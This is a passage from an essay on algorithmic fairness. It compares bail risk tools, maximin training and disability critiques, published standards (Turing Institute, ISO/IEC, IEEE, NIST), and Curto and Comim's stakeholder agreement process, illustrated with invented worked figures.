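Narayanan wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning organisations in which people and software together set goals, make policies and decide individual cases. Problems can arise at any of these levels.

Officials seldom state their goals in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators discover what they value by comparing actual policies, because they cannot rank liberty against security in the abstract. But a machine-learning model needs a stated objective before training begins, and the person who writes it may be an engineer with no authority to make the choice. Narayanan believes this has happened in organ transplantation, where allocation by algorithm has put utilitarian aims, such as maximising the years of life saved, ahead of other values without much public debate.

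Policy research can address questions that fairness criteria leave open, such as how dangerous a defendant must be before detention is justified. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

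How people handle individual cases matters as much as the model. Stevenson also studied Kentucky, where judges began to use risk assessments when setting bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants statewide, although release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups within each county. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Invented figures for two counties show how such a gap can arise.

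| | Rural county | Urban county | Both counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Increase in release rate, both groups | 20 points | 5 points | |
| Extra white defendants released | 180 | 25 | 205 (14.6%) |
| Extra Black defendants released | 20 | 25 | 45 (7.5%) |

White defendants gain almost twice as much overall, even though neither county treats the groups differently. An auditor who examined only the scores could not explain the gap.

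### When accurate records describe an unjust world

A bank or court may answer that it applies one accurate standard to everybody, and that the causes of the differences between groups are not its concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections. The first is Hellman's point about compounding injustice, which would apply to a bank that refuses Black applicants because they have less wealth as a result of discrimination. Hellman allows that other considerations can outweigh the reason not to compound an injustice, so the bank need not approve loans that applicants could never repay. The second objection, from Benjamin Eidelson, is that when poverty is correlated with race, the pattern itself does harm, and a bank has reason to avoid reinforcing it.

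The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2012) rejects impartiality as an ideal of moral reasoning in *O ideal da imparcialidade e o público cívico*, a Portuguese translation of a chapter from her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*. An impartial judge is supposed to set aside the details of the situation and all feelings and loyalties, and to reason from a viewpoint that anyone could share. Young argues that this is impossible, and also undesirable because those details belong in moral judgement. She also argues that the ideal lets dominant groups present their own perspective as universal and helps to justify hierarchies, since officials who believe they have already considered every viewpoint see no need to listen to the people concerned.

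The criticism applies well to labels, although Young was not writing about algorithms. If the classes meet in the evening, the city's seemingly neutral label, completing the scheme, partly measures whether a trainee has someone to look after their children. A perfectly accurate model would then favour people who can keep to a timetable that suits trainees without children. The base rates would correctly reflect who finishes under the present arrangements, but not whether those arrangements are just.

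Abandoning impartial rules would also carry risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Alex Albright on judges who could override bail recommendations based on risk scores. The judges were more likely to override a recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black. Young's criticism is a better reason to doubt that a standard is neutral than to let officials apply it inconsistently.

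### What developers can control and test

Developers can reply that they control a model, not society. A company that sells a bail tool cannot build affordable housing, and a defendant who appears in court tomorrow will not benefit from housing built in ten years. This is a good reason to keep improving models in the meantime, but a weaker defence for the organisation that commissions the model. The city cannot end poverty, but it can change the timetable, pay for childcare and offer more places. Narayanan likewise notes that employers can recruit more widely from underrepresented groups without changing their algorithms, though researchers have seldom studied what such measures cost or achieve.

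Targeting statistical disparities also has practical advantages. Narayanan acknowledges that bias is easier to measure in one central system than in many scattered human decisions, and that campaigners can appeal to existing discrimination law instead of winning support for new policies. Obermeyer and colleagues' study exposed a faulty label by comparing Black and white patients with equal scores, and replacing that label removed most of the disparity. This result counts against Narayanan's claim that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. In *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli summarise a companion chapter by the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who argues that no AI system can be wholly fair but that making algorithms fair is still a morally important aim.

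The charge of a category error therefore seems too strong, because a model's faults can harm people and developers can sometimes correct those faults. But these replies do not show that a fair model is enough to justify the policy it serves. Narayanan's textbook takes a moderate position that fits both points. It treats fairness measures as warnings that a whole system may be discriminatory, never as constraints to satisfy.

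A wider target is also harder to test. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes fairness, justice and equality as essentially contested, since people who share an abstract understanding of them may still disagree about how to realise them. Green accepts that the questions in the first step have no neutral answers, and complains that defenders of formal fairness tend to answer no even for bail. Green would give disadvantaged communities a significant voice in answering these questions. Narayanan puts more weight on persuading the wider public, and notes that redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States. The two approaches could lead to different decisions about the same system.

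Some parts of the wider target are fairly easy to measure. A court can count the people it jails and compare reoffending before and after it stops detaining people on minor charges. It is much harder to establish whether a reform has weakened a racial hierarchy. Narayanan admits that it is also hard to test whether fairer algorithms delay deeper reform, as many scholars claim.

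## Justice as a training objective and as a documented procedure

Even if the city moves its classes and pays for childcare, it still has to train a model and defend it. Some researchers build justice into training by changing the quantity that the program minimises. Standards bodies and public institutes have mostly written procedures instead, which set out what a team should decide, record and review but leave the team to judge what is fair.

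### Minimising the largest group loss

Ordinary training minimises the total error over all records, so a group that supplies a tenth of the records gets only a tenth of the weight. John Rawls's difference principle suggests another rule. It permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off people as much as possible. Philosophers call this the maximin rule because it maximises the minimum share.

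For a model, the share becomes a loss, and the task becomes minimising the largest loss. Write L_g(f) for the average loss of model f on the n_g records from group g, and N for the number of records in all k groups. Ordinary training chooses the f with the smallest

average loss = (n₁/N) × L₁(f) + … + (n_k/N) × L_k(f).

The worst-group rule chooses the f with the smallest

largest group loss = max{L₁(f), …, L_k(f)}.

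Suppose 1,000 people, 100 of them disabled, apply to the training scheme, and the team has three candidate models. The loss is the share of wrong decisions.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions about 900 non-disabled applicants | 90 (10%) | 126 (14%) | 198 (22%) |
| Wrong decisions about 100 disabled applicants | 40 (40%) | 20 (20%) | 22 (22%) |
| Average loss | 13% | 14.6% | 22% |
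| Largest group loss | 40% | 20% | 22% |

Model 1 has the best average. The worst-group (maximin) rule selects Model 2, which makes 20 fewer mistakes than Model 1 about disabled applicants and 36 more about everyone else. Model 3 is worse than Model 2 for both groups, so a developer would choose it only if they insisted on equal loss. The maximin rule avoids this result because it allows a gap between the groups when the gap helps the worse-off group.

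The rule can also favor a small gain for one group over a much larger loss for another. If a fourth model had a loss of 19% in both groups, the rule would rank it above Model 2. Switching to it would prevent one mistake about a disabled applicant and cause 45 about other people. Under Lazar and Stone's principle, the city could refuse this trade as disproportionate, but the formula contains no such limit.

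### What the formula leaves out of Rawls

In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues applied the maximin rule to software that suggests the next word as someone types. Such software works less well for African-American English than for standard American English because its training text contains less African-American English. The researchers treated predictive accuracy as a resource and trained the model so that the worse-served group received more of it.

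*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) argues that this departs from Rawls in two ways. Rawls required a society to secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity before applying the difference principle. He also measured people's positions by "primary goods", which include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Accuracy in a messaging app is at most a tiny part of these.

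Rawls was also writing about a different setting, namely a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economy, under idealised conditions in which citizens cooperate. Lundgard doubts that such a theory belongs in the design of a messaging app and concludes that the developers misapplied it, but does not decide whether the theory itself is flawed. The city's scheme is closer to Rawls's subject because a government runs it. But places on a course are opportunities, so a follower of Rawls would first ask whether equally able and motivated people have the same chance to enter and finish it.

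The worst-group rule can even pick out the wrong people, because it identifies the worst off by a model's mistakes on one task, whereas Rawls identified them by their position in society. If wealthy applicants' outcomes were the hardest to predict, perhaps because many leave for better offers, developers following the rule would focus their effort on wealthy applicants.

### Lundgard's objection about disability

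A principle of distribution needs a measure, which specifies what to distribute, and a rule, which specifies how. Lundgard's main objection concerns the measure, and would apply even if developers followed Rawls's rule perfectly. It extends an argument that the economist Amartya Sen made against Rawls in 1979:

1. Resources are means to other things, and people differ in what they can do with the same resources.
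2. Some of these differences arise because societies build workplaces, websites and streets for people without disabilities.
3. A measure that counts only resources can therefore show disabled people as equal to others when they are not.
4. Fair machine learning usually measures something similar, such as accuracy or the number of opportunities a group receives, so its models inherit the same bias.

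Lundgard illustrates this with job platforms that send promising candidates a timed online test. Suppose a platform corrects for past discrimination by sending more tests to disabled candidates. If the tests don't work with screen readers, the software that reads web pages aloud to blind people, a blind candidate may be unable to complete one. Counting the tests sent would then show progress where there was none. The barrier matters because disabled people already have far less access to work. In 2018, 19% of disabled adults in the United States had jobs, compared with 66% of other adults.

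The worst-group rule can have the same problem. Suppose the city's course materials don't work with screen readers, so 95 of 100 blind applicants would drop out. A model that rejects all 100 makes only five mistakes, a loss of 5%. Under the rule, blind applicants would count as the best-served group, and training would focus on other groups.

A defender of resource measures could reply that the platform counted the wrong thing. Counting job offers instead of tests would have exposed the barrier. Lundgard anticipates this kind of reply and answers that the usual objection to resources would apply to job offers too. That is true in principle, since a blind person who gets an offer may also find the workplace inaccessible. Still, a better resource measure would catch many of the failures that worry Lundgard. Giving disabled people more of a resource is a weaker remedy, because it may not remove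 the barrier and can imply that they are to be pitied.

Sen and other critics of Rawls would measure capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities to do and be what they value. For the training scheme, this would mean assessing whether each applicant could actually attend, follow and finish the course. Followers of Rawls object that such a measure needs a lot of personal information and makes people in different circumstances hard to compare. Lundgard thinks the public could check a capability measure in theory, but is less sure that they could in practice.

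Training with the maximin rule requires one number per group to determine which group is worst off. If blind applicants do worse on access and rural applicants on travel, there may be no single worst-off group. Lundgard therefore proposes applying the capability approach through a participatory and democratic process.

Lundgard does not quantify the harm done by the wrong measure in either case. He suggests that speakers of African-American English might find accurate predictions of their dialect insulting instead of helpful, but acknowledges that nobody knows. Hashimoto and colleagues had tested their software on anonymous online workers, whom they asked to respond as if they spoke the dialect.

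### Repairing past wrongs

The worst-group rule depends only on present losses, whereas a reparative rule would give priority to people because someone wronged them. *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), a guide for developers, includes demands for reparations in its account of social justice, along with other ways to restore rights, opportunities and resources to people who were denied them.

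The two rules can favour different groups. Suppose the city illegally rejected applicants from its eastern district for ten years, and 200 of them would have completed the course. A reparative rule might reserve 200 future places for the district, even if the current model predicts its residents' outcomes more accurately than anyone else's. The worst-group rule would instead favour recent immigrants whose outcomes the model predicts badly, even though the city owes them no repair because it has never wronged them.

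A developer could try to repair the harm to the eastern district's residents by giving their records extra weight in training. That would make the model more accurate for them, but it might only refuse them more reliably. Reserved places or compensation would come closer to restoring what they lost. Such repair goes further than Hellman's argument against compounding injustice, which does not by itself require it.

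To use a reparative rule, the city would have to establish who suffered the wrong, whether their children or neighbours inherit the claim, and when it has done enough to repair the wrong. It cannot answer these questions from training data, and a development team has no obvious authority to answer them.

### The Turing Institute's workbook

Procedures can accommodate any of these ideas of justice because they don't commit a team to one. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, produced a detailed example for British civil servants, *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023). The document sets a minimum standard of doing no discriminatory harm, then distinguishes six kinds of fairness. Most of its cases are illustrations that don't refer to a specific project.

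| Kind of fairness | What it requires | How a project can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Representative, accurate, relevant and recent data | A tool for diagnosing obsessive-compulsive disorder learns from clinics that few people from ethnic minorities use |
| Application | A purpose that does not worsen injustice and that affected people accept | A child-protection model focuses social workers on removing children and distracts them from supporting families |
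| Model design and development | No discriminatory labels, features or inferences | A cervical screening model selects only patients whose records say "female", so it misses transgender men whose records say "male" |
| Metric-based | Lawful, justified and public fairness criteria | A skin-diagnosis model performs equally across ethnic groups but worse on darker skin |
| System implementation | Trained users who consider each person's circumstances | Pathologists trust a tumour detector that wrongly treats fat tissue as a sign of health |
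| Ecosystem | Institutions and funding that do not entrench inequality | Funders support health apps that disadvantaged people cannot easily use |

The skin-diagnosis case shows why the choice of groups matters as much as the choice of criterion. The model met its target for Black patients as a whole but performed worse for those with darker skin. Its developers responded by adding images of darker skin and comparing error rates by skin tone instead of ethnicity.

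Teams apply the six kinds of fairness through two main documents. In the bias self-assessment, a team studies a list of biases that can arise at each stage, identifies those that might affect its project, and records what it will do about them. In the fairness position statement, the team names its chosen fairness criteria and explains the choice in plain language. It then publishes the statement so that everyone affected can review it.

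| Stage | What the team produces or decides | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Project planning | First bias self-assessment; a factsheet on the data; whether the purpose is acceptable | Project team, with views from affected people |
| Problem formulation | The label and any proxy | Technical and non-technical members, with outside views |
| Design and development | Fairness criteria, then the fairness position statement | Project team, with legal or other experts where appropriate |
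| Before release | A training plan for the people who will use the system | Project team |
| Each relevant stage, and after each stakeholder impact assessment | An updated bias self-assessment | Project team |

Leslie and colleagues address the instructions for both documents to the project team and do not ask a named official to sign either. The Alan Turing Institute's wider framework puts governance actions in a separate "live document". The institute adapted that framework for the UK's Department for Business and Trade in *Process Based Governance in Action* (2024).

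For the training scheme, the city might write in a position statement: "We require equal error rates in both groups, so that a capable applicant's chances do not depend on their group. As a result, we expect half of the people we admit from group B to drop out, compared with a fifth from group A." The city could defend predictive parity just as clearly. Applicants would learn from such a statement which policy the city had chosen and what drawbacks it expected, though the statement wouldn't show which policy was just.

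The team writes the statement after it has settled on the criteria, so public review comes late, which limits the statement's usefulness. Leslie and colleagues also ask for earlier consultation, including when the most accurate model serves a marginalised group badly (the choice between Models 1 and 2), but only "where possible". The SAF process, by contrast, makes stakeholders' agreement central.

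### The international standards and NIST's guidance

In October 2024, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks*. It covers the whole lifecycle and applies to organisations of any size. The final draft, which went to a vote that June, gives more exact instructions about testing than the Turing workbook does.

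Under that ISO/IEC draft, an organisation must set its error limits before it evaluates the system and justify them in writing. This prevents a team from choosing limits to fit its results. Limits on outputs must be numerical, such as a maximum false positive rate. If the system works better for some groups than for others, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why. It must also document its data sources, test plan and choice of metrics.

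The organisation has to set its own conditions for repeating the tests. ISO/IEC suggests considering a repeat when the model is retrained, when it has new users, locations or uses, and when the relation between its inputs and outcomes changes. Changing social norms can also justify a new assessment.

Such a standard needs more than numerical tests. Testing the health-cost tool against recorded costs, for example, would probably have revealed few problems. ISO/IEC also asks organisations to consider, where appropriate, how using a label in place of something unobserved can have unintended effects. Considering this could have led the tool's developers to compare cost with illness.

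Raising decision thresholds gives more people positive outcomes when a high score counts against them, as in a prediction of crime. The draft presents this as a general tendency, but in the training scheme a higher threshold would mean fewer admissions.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers approved its own standard, IEEE 7003-2024, in December 2024 and published it in January 2025. IEEE (2025) describes it as a set of processes for choosing validation data, communicating the limits within which an algorithm should operate, and preventing users from misreading its results, such as by mistaking correlation for causation. The standard centres on a document called a Bias Profile. IEEE wants developers to optimise "productive bias", which guides useful predictions, while reducing harmful bias. Productive bias resembles the inductive bias that every learning program needs.

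NIST, the US standards institute, advises organisations in its AI risk management playbook to understand, manage and document their legal requirements. It warns that courts and regulators do not apply tests for disparate impact uniformly, and that debiasing methods which use demographic information may conflict with the law. This complicates both worst-group and reparative rules, because developers need to know who belongs to which group to apply them. ISO/IEC suggests a partial solution for testing, in which a lender leaves gender out of a credit model but keeps it in a separate record to check the results. NIST's earlier guidance by Schwartz and colleagues covers the lifecycle more broadly.

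| | Who chooses the criterion | What the organisation records | What prompts a new review | Whether some bias remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie and colleagues | The project team, with advice | Possible biases, planned remedies, chosen criteria and reasons | A new lifecycle stage or stakeholder impact assessment | Trade-offs between criteria are unavoidable |
| ISO/IEC (final draft) | The organisation, before testing | Error limits and their justification, data sources, tests, differences between groups | Conditions the organisation sets, such as retraining or new uses | Developers cannot anticipate every real-world situation |
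| IEEE | The standard's users; IEEE's summary prescribes no criterion | A Bias Profile and the limits of proper use | Use outside those limits would be an obvious reason | The stated aim is to reduce harm |
| NIST | The organisation, within the law | Legal requirements and how it meets them | Repeated lifecycle stages, including monitoring | Schwartz and colleagues say zero risk is impossible |

None of these bodies promises a system free of bias. Gerlinde Weger, who chaired the IEEE working group, says in IEEE SA's *The Bias Against Bias* that people "will always be impacted by and influence bias". Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, says in its specification that AI "will almost inevitably reflect biases" and that organisations should therefore concentrate on finding and managing the unwanted ones. Danish Standards also declines to define fairness, leaving readers to apply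 the law and their own values.

These procedures leave considerable power with the organisation that builds or buys the system. A company could set generous error limits, justify them in writing, pass its own tests and still comply. Publishing the reasons would at least give critics something specific to dispute. ISO/IEC's draft goes further by requiring an organisation to name the stakeholders involved in its decisions, who must then say whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. But the clause on acceptance criteria does not specify what happens if they are dissatisfied.

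## The view that justice is a continuing agreement with stakeholders

Curto and Comim (2023) propose a Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness (SAF), a process in which the people a system affects share in deciding what is fair from the beginning. Under the workbooks and standards, by contrast, an organisation makes that decision itself and then explains it or asks for comments. SAF doesn't prescribe a definition of fairness. The team and the people affected work out terms for one particular system, publish the drawbacks, and return to the terms whenever the system changes.

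### Why a procedure instead of a definition

Curto and Comim start by noting that the mathematical criteria conflict with one another and that different theories of justice support different systems. Some critics think Rawls's theory makes sense only in liberal capitalist societies, and Young holds that every interpretation of fairness contains premises from its social setting. Curto and Comim conclude that no single interpretation can govern all machine-learning systems, so developers need a way to reach one for the particular system they are building.

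Disagreement doesn't prove that no interpretation of justice is correct, since most people might reject the correct one. But the argument needs only the weaker premise that a development team cannot show the public it has found the right theory and has no special authority to impose one. It also relies on the idea that people who will live with a system's decisions have some claim to a say in them.

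Several philosophers hold that justice depends on such a hearing. Adela Cortina describes fairness as an agreement that people could discover through dialogue if others really took them into account. Young writes that rational reflection on justice begins in a hearing. Habermas (1998) defends a "discourse principle", which says that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse, a discussion of the reasons for and against the norm. He argues that where people's lives and interests differ widely, nobody can work out alone what everyone else could accept. For instance, a team whose members all have childcare may never consider how an evening timetable affects applicants who have none.

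Habermas sets demanding conditions for such a discussion. According to the encyclopedia entry *Discourse Ethics*, anyone able to speak and act may take part, question any claim, introduce any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may coerce them. His principle concerns what people could agree to under these conditions, but a development team can only record what particular people agreed to in particular meetings. Habermas also describes practical discourse as a procedure for testing proposed norms, "not for producing justified norms", according to *Habermas' Theory of Discourse Ethics*. Somebody therefore has to draft the proposals, and in the SAF process the project team does much of that work.

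The process grew out of Curto's doctoral thesis on bias against poor people, which Comim supervised and Cortina helped examine. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, a news item from IQS, the Barcelona university school where Curto defended the thesis, reports that she found this bias in word embeddings trained on news, Twitter and Wikipedia. This background may explain why Curto and Comim consider the usual focus on race and gender too coarse. Their list of grounds for discrimination, based on human rights treaties, includes property and social origin, although it leaves disability under "other status".

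### The nine stages

A multidisciplinary team runs the process. The team has to involve everyone the system affects, including members of dominant groups, but it pays special attention to vulnerable groups.

| Stage | What happens | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Identify stakeholders, agree on objectives and decide whether to use AI | The team studies the social and legal setting and the likely harms, then identifies everyone affected; together they question the project's aims | Team and stakeholders' representatives | Two assessments, agreed fairness objectives and a decision on whether to build |
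| 1. Define users' needs | The team learns about users' lives and values, and ranks their preferences where these conflict | Team, learning from users, including vulnerable groups | A record of needs, with reasons for the ranking |
| 2. Start the project | The organisation builds a diverse team, whose members examine their own biases | Team | A list of bias risks for the business plan |
| 3. Frame the design | People describe experiences of exclusion and help to design the system | Team and stakeholders, in joint sessions | A design that takes these experiences into account |
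| 4. Train the model | The team checks the data for proxies, human influence and blind spots, and puts quality before quantity | Team; people who share data should receive something of value | A checked dataset, often a smaller one, and a trained model |
| 5. Program against bias | The team applies debiasing methods, because real-world data may not reflect the agreed values | Team | An adjusted model |
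| 6. Test and repeat | The team tests each bias risk in isolation and studies how the model and its surroundings affect each other | Team, with feedback from users | Test results and revised prototypes |
| 7. Launch | The team defines indicators of the system's effects, and stakeholders help to validate the launch | Team, users and other stakeholders | Public indicators and feedback |
| 8. Monitor | The team consults stakeholders again, revisits the objectives and investigates the bias that remains | Team and stakeholders | Updated objectives and a public account of remaining bias |

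Stage 0 gives stakeholders the unusual power to conclude that nobody needs the system, in which case the organisation should not develop it. They can challenge efficiency, accuracy and technical novelty as reasons to build it, and none of these justifies a project by itself. The city's stakeholders could decide to keep the caseworkers, draw lots, or spend the money on more places.

Curto and Comim say that stakeholders must "feel empowered" to reach this conclusion, which is weaker than having a right to enforce it. A company that has already signed a contract may listen to their views and proceed anyway. The city could strengthen the stakeholders' power by withholding money for the model until they have decided.

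The order of the stages creates further problems. The team decides who counts as a stakeholder at stage 0, but the organisation doesn't try to make the team diverse until stage 2. Stakeholders agree on objectives at stage 0, but the team defines its indicators at stage 7, after it has seen the test results, so it could choose indicators on which the system does well. ISO/IEC's draft avoids this second problem by making an organisation set its limits before testing. A city that adopted the SAF process could fix both problems by diversifying the team and defining the indicators earlier.

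Curto and Comim's approach also has two more technical gaps. First, testing each risk in isolation may hide trade-offs, since Elzayn and Goldin found that methods that reduced one kind of disparity tended to increase another. Second, Curto and Comim ask the team to look for proxies in the data, but their account of the stages doesn't single out the choice of label, which caused most of the disparity in the health-cost tool. The joint design sessions at stage 3 would be a natural place to discuss that choice.

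The process has no final stage because a team must repeat it whenever it revises or retunes the model. The objectives can also change as society becomes more critical of practices it once accepted. Curto and Comim don't specify how large a revision must be to require repeating the process. A team that retrains its model every week cannot go through nine stages of consultation each time, so the agreement would need to distinguish routine updates from changes that require a new discussion. Curto and Comim recommend starting with a pilot project whose stakeholders are easy to identify.

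Curto and Comim's journal article, published in July 2023, has the same stages, risks and minimum standard as their March preprint. At stage 2, they argue in both versions that practical ethics is less about outside rules than about "procedural regularity". The preprint adds "or phronesis", Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. Dropping the phrase from the article makes sense, because a team can follow the same procedure every time and still judge a particular case poorly.

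### What developers must disclose

Curto and Comim want developers to publish enough for people to make an informed decision about whether to use a system. Across the stages and the list of risks, they ask for:

- the agreed objectives on bias and on participation, with regular assessments of both;
- the reasons for ranking some users' preferences above others;
- the trade-offs that the team and stakeholders accepted;
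- indicators of the system's effects on stakeholders, at launch and afterwards;
- the biases that remain.

This would tell an applicant far more than a statement that the city's model is "fair". But the caseworker, not the applicant, uses the score, and the applicant can avoid it only by not applying. Disclosure would give applicants a real choice only if the city also offered another route, such as an assessment by a person. Curto and Comim cite the argument that an explainable system is inherently fairer because people can decide whether to use it, but that argument is much weaker for systems people cannot avoid. Publication still helps charities, journalists and officials challenge the city, which Curto and Comim also intend.

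### An invented case

The following case is invented. The training scheme again has 1,000 applicants from each group, of whom 500 in A and 200 in B would finish. At stage 0 the city invites applicants from both groups, people who dropped out in earlier years, trainers, caseworkers and a local employer. The team presents the two familiar models and two other options. The first keeps the predictive-parity model's selections and equalises selection rates by offering 300 more places, by lot, to applicants from B whom it did not select. The second uses no model and draws lots for 700 places among all 2,000 applicants. The figures for both lotteries are averages.

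| | Equal error rates | Predictive parity | Equal selection rates | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A and B | 50% and 32% | 50% and 20% | 50% and 50% | 35% and 35% |
| Completers admitted, A and B | 400 and 160 | 400 and 160 | 400 and 175 | 175 and 70 |
| Non-completers admitted, A and B | 100 and 160 | 100 and 40 | 100 and 325 | 175 and 280 |
| Places needed | 820 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 |

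A representative of group B prefers equal error rates to predictive parity because B would receive 120 more places. A trainer points out that all 120 would go to people who would drop out. A former trainee from B replies that she dropped out because she had nobody to look after her son, and that the city is treating a problem with its own timetable as a fact about her. They then discuss what 120 places cost and what else the money could buy.

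The group rejects the lottery, which would admit 245 completers instead of 560. It settles on predictive parity, on condition that the city spends the price of the 120 places on childcare for trainees. The written agreement contains:

- the aim, which is to admit people who can finish with reasonable support;
- the expected results, including that the city will admit half of A's applicants and a fifth of B's;
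- the reasons for the choice, and the objection of B's representative, who accepts the terms but still thinks a fifth is too few;
- the date by which the childcare must open;
- the figures the city will publish each term, by group.

The parties also agree to meet again and reopen the terms if the city changes the model or misses the childcare date, if fewer than 75% of the people admitted from either group finish, or if a group that nobody considered complains of unfair treatment.

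The agreement would also need to be reopened if the childcare succeeded. Suppose it allows another 200 people in B to finish, which raises B's base rate to 40%, while the model's error rates stay the same. The model would then admit 320 completers and 30 non-completers from B, so 91% of the people admitted from B would finish, compared with 80% from A. If nobody reviewed the agreement, it would become unfair by its own terms, because the model would no longer satisfy predictive parity and the city would in effect be holding B's applicants to a stricter standard than A's.

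### Unequal power, cover and cost

The invented meeting went smoothly because none of the participants were afraid, bored or pretending. *SAF* lists eleven risks in a table and replies to each. The most serious risks are about how real participants would behave.

Consultation can worsen an existing imbalance if powerful participants give little weight to what vulnerable groups say. Curto and Comim reply that the team must discuss how to handle this before it invites anyone, and bring in experts if necessary. That is sensible, but the team usually works for the most powerful participant. An applicant who depends on the city for housing or benefits may also be reluctant to criticise its officials, even in a well-chaired meeting. Habermas's ban on coercion is hard to satisfy when one side can affect the other's income.

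A company may use participation as cover, holding meetings to legitimise a decision it has already made. Curto and Comim reply that stakeholders should agree on objectives, the organisation should publish them, and participation should count as effective only if the objectives are met and the stakeholders judge it positively. This is a better safeguard than a promise to listen, because outsiders can check the published objectives. It works less well if the company steers people towards easy objectives or writes the satisfaction survey itself. Curto and Comim also welcome that the process distributes responsibility for decisions. They hold the company responsible for identifying the stakeholders and for the values in its technology, but a company facing complaints could still answer that the community had agreed.

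Participants need a lot of time to understand a model and weigh its trade-offs. Curto and Comim would limit the discussion to one specific system and have the team help. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) had 18 people devise fairness criteria for credit ratings, and found that even this narrow task, though feasible, was "lengthy, demanding, and complex". Helping participants also gives the team influence over what they see. Curto and Comim's reply doesn't mention payment, without which people with spare time are likely to be overrepresented.

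The answer on incentives is the least convincing. Organisations may see the process as an overhead. Curto and Comim respond that pressure from employees and users is growing, and cite a survey in which 63% of technology workers said they needed more time and resources to think about the impact of their work. But the survey shows what workers want, and employers decide how much time they get. A city could make the process a condition of its contracts, which would give suppliers a stronger reason to follow it.

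Curto and Comim answer some objections mainly by restating their design. They respond to the worry that firms favour the stakeholders they already deal with by saying that stage 0 requires everyone affected to be represented. They give a similar answer about people in the Global South, who are often subject to systems built elsewhere. An organisation that ignored these people before could ignore this requirement too. Curto and Comim accept that somebody still has to write guidelines for checking whether an organisation has followed the process.

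### The minimum standard

Curto and Comim acknowledge that a system can discriminate even when stakeholders helped design it. They therefore add that the results should, at a minimum, comply with demographic parity and "negative dominance", so that, for example, Black applicants are not the majority of the people an employer rejects.

Both criteria come from *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020), a study of European Union discrimination law. A result fails demographic parity if a protected group makes up a larger share of the people refused than of the people admitted. It fails the negative dominance test only if the group makes up more than half of the people refused and less than half of those admitted. Any result that fails the second test must also fail the first, so negative dominance adds nothing to Curto and Comim's floor.

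The city's two models fail both tests. The last column shows what would happen if only 100 people applied from group B.

| | Equal error rates | Predictive parity | Predictive parity, 100 applicants from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's share of people admitted | 39% | 29% | 4% |
| B's share of people refused | 58% | 62% | 14% |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Negative dominance test | Fails | Fails | Passes |

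In the last column the city still refuses 80% of B's applicants and 50% of A's, yet it passes the second test because B is small. Wachter and colleagues object to the test because it protects minorities least. The test also lets an organisation "divide and conquer", for instance by splitting women into ethnic subgroups so that none forms a majority of the people refused. They urge judges to use demographic disparity instead.

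More importantly, Wachter and colleagues treat these figures as evidence for a court to weigh. An organisation whose rule disadvantages a protected group can still defend the rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. Courts also don't insist on exact equality. In one case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women in the UK workforce had worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal, and the European Court of Justice considered the gap too small to show indirect discrimination. Curto and Comim instead turn such figures into a condition that every outcome must meet.

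Such a condition fits poorly with the rest of their method. They write that the SAF process "does not constrain the choices of stakeholders", and they class demographic parity among the mechanical interpretations of fairness that Young criticises. If the floor is binding, it invalidates both the invented agreement and the equal-error rule that B's representative preferred. The city would have to cut A's places to match B's or adopt something like the third option, in which 325 of the 500 people admitted from B drop out. With unequal base rates, the floor would also rule out equal error rates unless stakeholders accepted decisions no better than a lottery.

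A defender could answer that every fair procedure needs limits, because a majority should not be able to vote away a minority's rights, and weak participants may agree to bad terms under pressure. This is a good argument for some floor, but not for equal selection rates in particular, and the health-cost tool suggests that they are the wrong one. Black patients made up about 12% of the patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, so strictly equal selection rates would have cut their share of those identified for extra care from 17.7% to about 12%, whereas correcting the bias raised it to 46.5%. If the floor applies only when a protected group is underrepresented among those selected, the biased tool would have met it.

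Wachter and colleagues' own proposal, conditional demographic disparity, would fit an open procedure better. It compares people who share a relevant attribute and gives the size of any gap between groups, without setting a threshold for what is acceptable. Suppose that, under the equal-error rule, the city admits 70% of applicants who finished school and 20% of those who did not, regardless of group. If 600 people in A and 240 in B finished school, the overall admission rates are 50% and 32%, but the gap disappears when the city compares people with the same schooling. Stakeholders could then discuss whether schooling is an acceptable reason for the difference or only passes on the effects of worse schools in B's neighbourhoods. At a minimum, the city could be required to explain every large gap to the people it affects and remove those it cannot justify.

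### When people disagree, or agree on something unjust

Curto and Comim expect tension among stakeholders and want the team to work with them until they reach terms acceptable to all. Their proposal sets no voting rule, deadline or means of appeal. *EARN Fairness* (2024) offers more structure. Each person ranks three preferred metrics and gives reasons before the group negotiates, but it also requires consensus.

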